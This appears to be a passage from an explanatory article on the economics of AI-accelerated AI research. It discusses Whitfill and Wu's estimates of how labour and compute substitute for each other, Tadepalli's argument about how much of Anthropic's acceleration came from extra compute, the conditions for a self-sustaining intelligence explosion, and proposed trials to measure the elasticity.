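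The other inputs are rough too. The staff numbers include people who don't do research. Reliable wage data exist only for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years as a nonprofit, so the other wage figures came from job adverts, salary websites and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess which chips each company was using.

When they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 makes the inputs complements. In practice, an elasticity of 0.89 would not constrain progress much for a long time. With equal weights, the ceiling would be about 300 times today's pace. The near-frontier estimate stayed close to zero.

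Prices may not be the real cause of the labs' choices either. Better research software, for example, could raise researchers' pay by making them more valuable, and also let each of them use more compute. It would then look as if labs had replaced labour with compute because labour had become more expensive, even if they hadn't. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for this by using general wage levels in each lab's area, and got similar results (2.77 and 0.13). But all the data describe human researchers, whose numbers grew gradually. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu helped write a year later, calls their findings inconclusive.

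### How much of Anthropic's acceleration came from compute?

The relationship between labour and compute also affects estimates of how much AI contributed to the recent acceleration at Anthropic. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli argues that the true share is below 50%, because Anthropic had a strong incentive to add R&D compute as AI made its researchers more productive.

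Suppose AI doubles researchers' productivity. They have twice as many ideas ready to test, which makes extra compute more valuable. Under Greenblatt's rule, a lab that can buy compute at a constant price should double its compute too. Progress then doubles, with labour contributing a factor of 2^0.55 = 1.46 and compute a factor of 2^0.45 = 1.37. On a log scale, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, leaving 20% for other causes.

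If this is what happened, Anthropic did not learn more from each unit of compute. Its algorithms improved faster because it had proportionally more labour and ran proportionally more experiments. Any savings from better design or fewer bugs would have been small, or other inefficiencies would have cancelled them out.

The argument assumes that Anthropic could expand its R&D compute quickly and without the unit cost rising. That may be wrong, since chips are scarce and diverting them from customers loses revenue. If compute had grown more slowly, AI labour would deserve more of the credit. But for labour to account for 80% of the combined gain from labour and compute, Anthropic would need to have added only 24% more R&D compute when productivity doubled. Under the same rule, this would make sense only if each doubling of compute more than doubled the cost of the next unit.

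Tadepalli maintains that the main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rule. A larger exponent for compute would strengthen it. If the exponent were two-thirds, as the estimate of researchers' salaries suggests, AI's share of the acceleration would be only about 27%.

Public spending figures fit the argument but don't confirm it. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, when it was $433 million, according to You. But if ideas get harder to find, a lab needs more compute every year just to maintain its pace. Compute could explain an acceleration only if R&D compute had grown faster than before, and the public figures don't show this. Anthropic has proposed a standard way to measure how labs allocate their compute, which would make the argument easier to check.

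METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. Anthropic had a reason to buy the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, so without AI it might have had neither the labour nor the compute. On that view, both count as effects of AI. But a government that wanted to slow AI progress would need to know what would happen with the AI labour but without the extra compute. Tadepalli concludes that the case for limits on R&D compute is stronger than METR's figure suggests.

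### What would make the acceleration sustain itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates how much improvements in AI would have to speed up research for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. Each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

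The paper estimates that the actual figure has been about 9% since early 2025. Anthropic's best model gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. If researchers became four times as productive over that period, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point added about 9% to their productivity (1.09^16 ≈ 4). But according to the paper, the gain per point is probably rising as models become more useful for research.

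If labour and experiment compute are complements, a shortage of compute would reduce the gain per point. A better model might have better ideas, but labs could test fewer of them. Higher information yield could delay this effect. However, a single 2.5-fold improvement would not sustain an acceleration, because that depends on how much each new model adds. The yield would have to rise again with every generation.

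AI labour is also starting to compete with experiments for chips. According to the paper, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share may have been tiny, but a lab can't keep increasing it at this rate without taking compute from experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found that a software intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of simulations. This result doesn't answer the compute objection, because the model deliberately leaves out compute limits on experiments and includes only the compute that the AI researchers themselves run on. Adding a limit on experiments would presumably lower the figure.

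The model's threshold is that each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double the AI labour that a fixed set of chips can supply. Even without that limit, the central estimate was only slightly above the threshold, at 1.07 doublings, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. A lab with such a small margin could fall below the threshold if experiments slowed its research even slightly.

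### Measuring the elasticity

The most direct test would be to give randomly chosen research teams different amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned to run randomised trials. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that such trials would be expensive and suggests two cheaper options. A lab could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

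The survey would be easy to run, but doubling the labour is too small a change to reveal much about ρ. With equal weights, it would make research 1.38 times as fast if ρ is −0.4 and 1.41 times as fast if ρ is 0, and no manager can estimate progress precisely enough to tell these apart. Managers could instead imagine having a hundred times as many researchers, but they have no experience of that.

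AI labour makes a much larger experiment practical. With a hundred times the labour and the same compute, a team would progress about 4 times as fast if ρ is −0.4, 6 times if it is −0.2, and 10 times if it is 0. A lab could tell these results apart with far fewer teams. The teams would also need time to change how they work. If Jones is right about factories, a two-week trial could make compute look like a tighter bottleneck than it would be after a few months.

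The lab would also have to decide how to count AI labour. A discussion on Redwood Research's blog points out that AI changes what work people do, so it isn't enough to ask how much faster they finish tasks or what share of the work AI does. For example, people using AI write far more code than they would if they simply worked faster. A trial could avoid some of this problem by recording how many AI models each team used and measuring how much its algorithms improved, instead of how much code it wrote.

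Finally, the trial should vary the size of the experiments as well as the total compute, because Whitfill and Wu's result depended on whether labs need near-frontier runs. Some teams could use their compute for runs of any size, while others could use the same amount only for small runs. The lab would then test both groups' best ideas on a large model. If the restricted teams did about as well, the lab could replace many of its near-frontier experiments with labour and small runs. If they did much worse, compute would still limit the lab's progress, even if its small experiments were very efficient.
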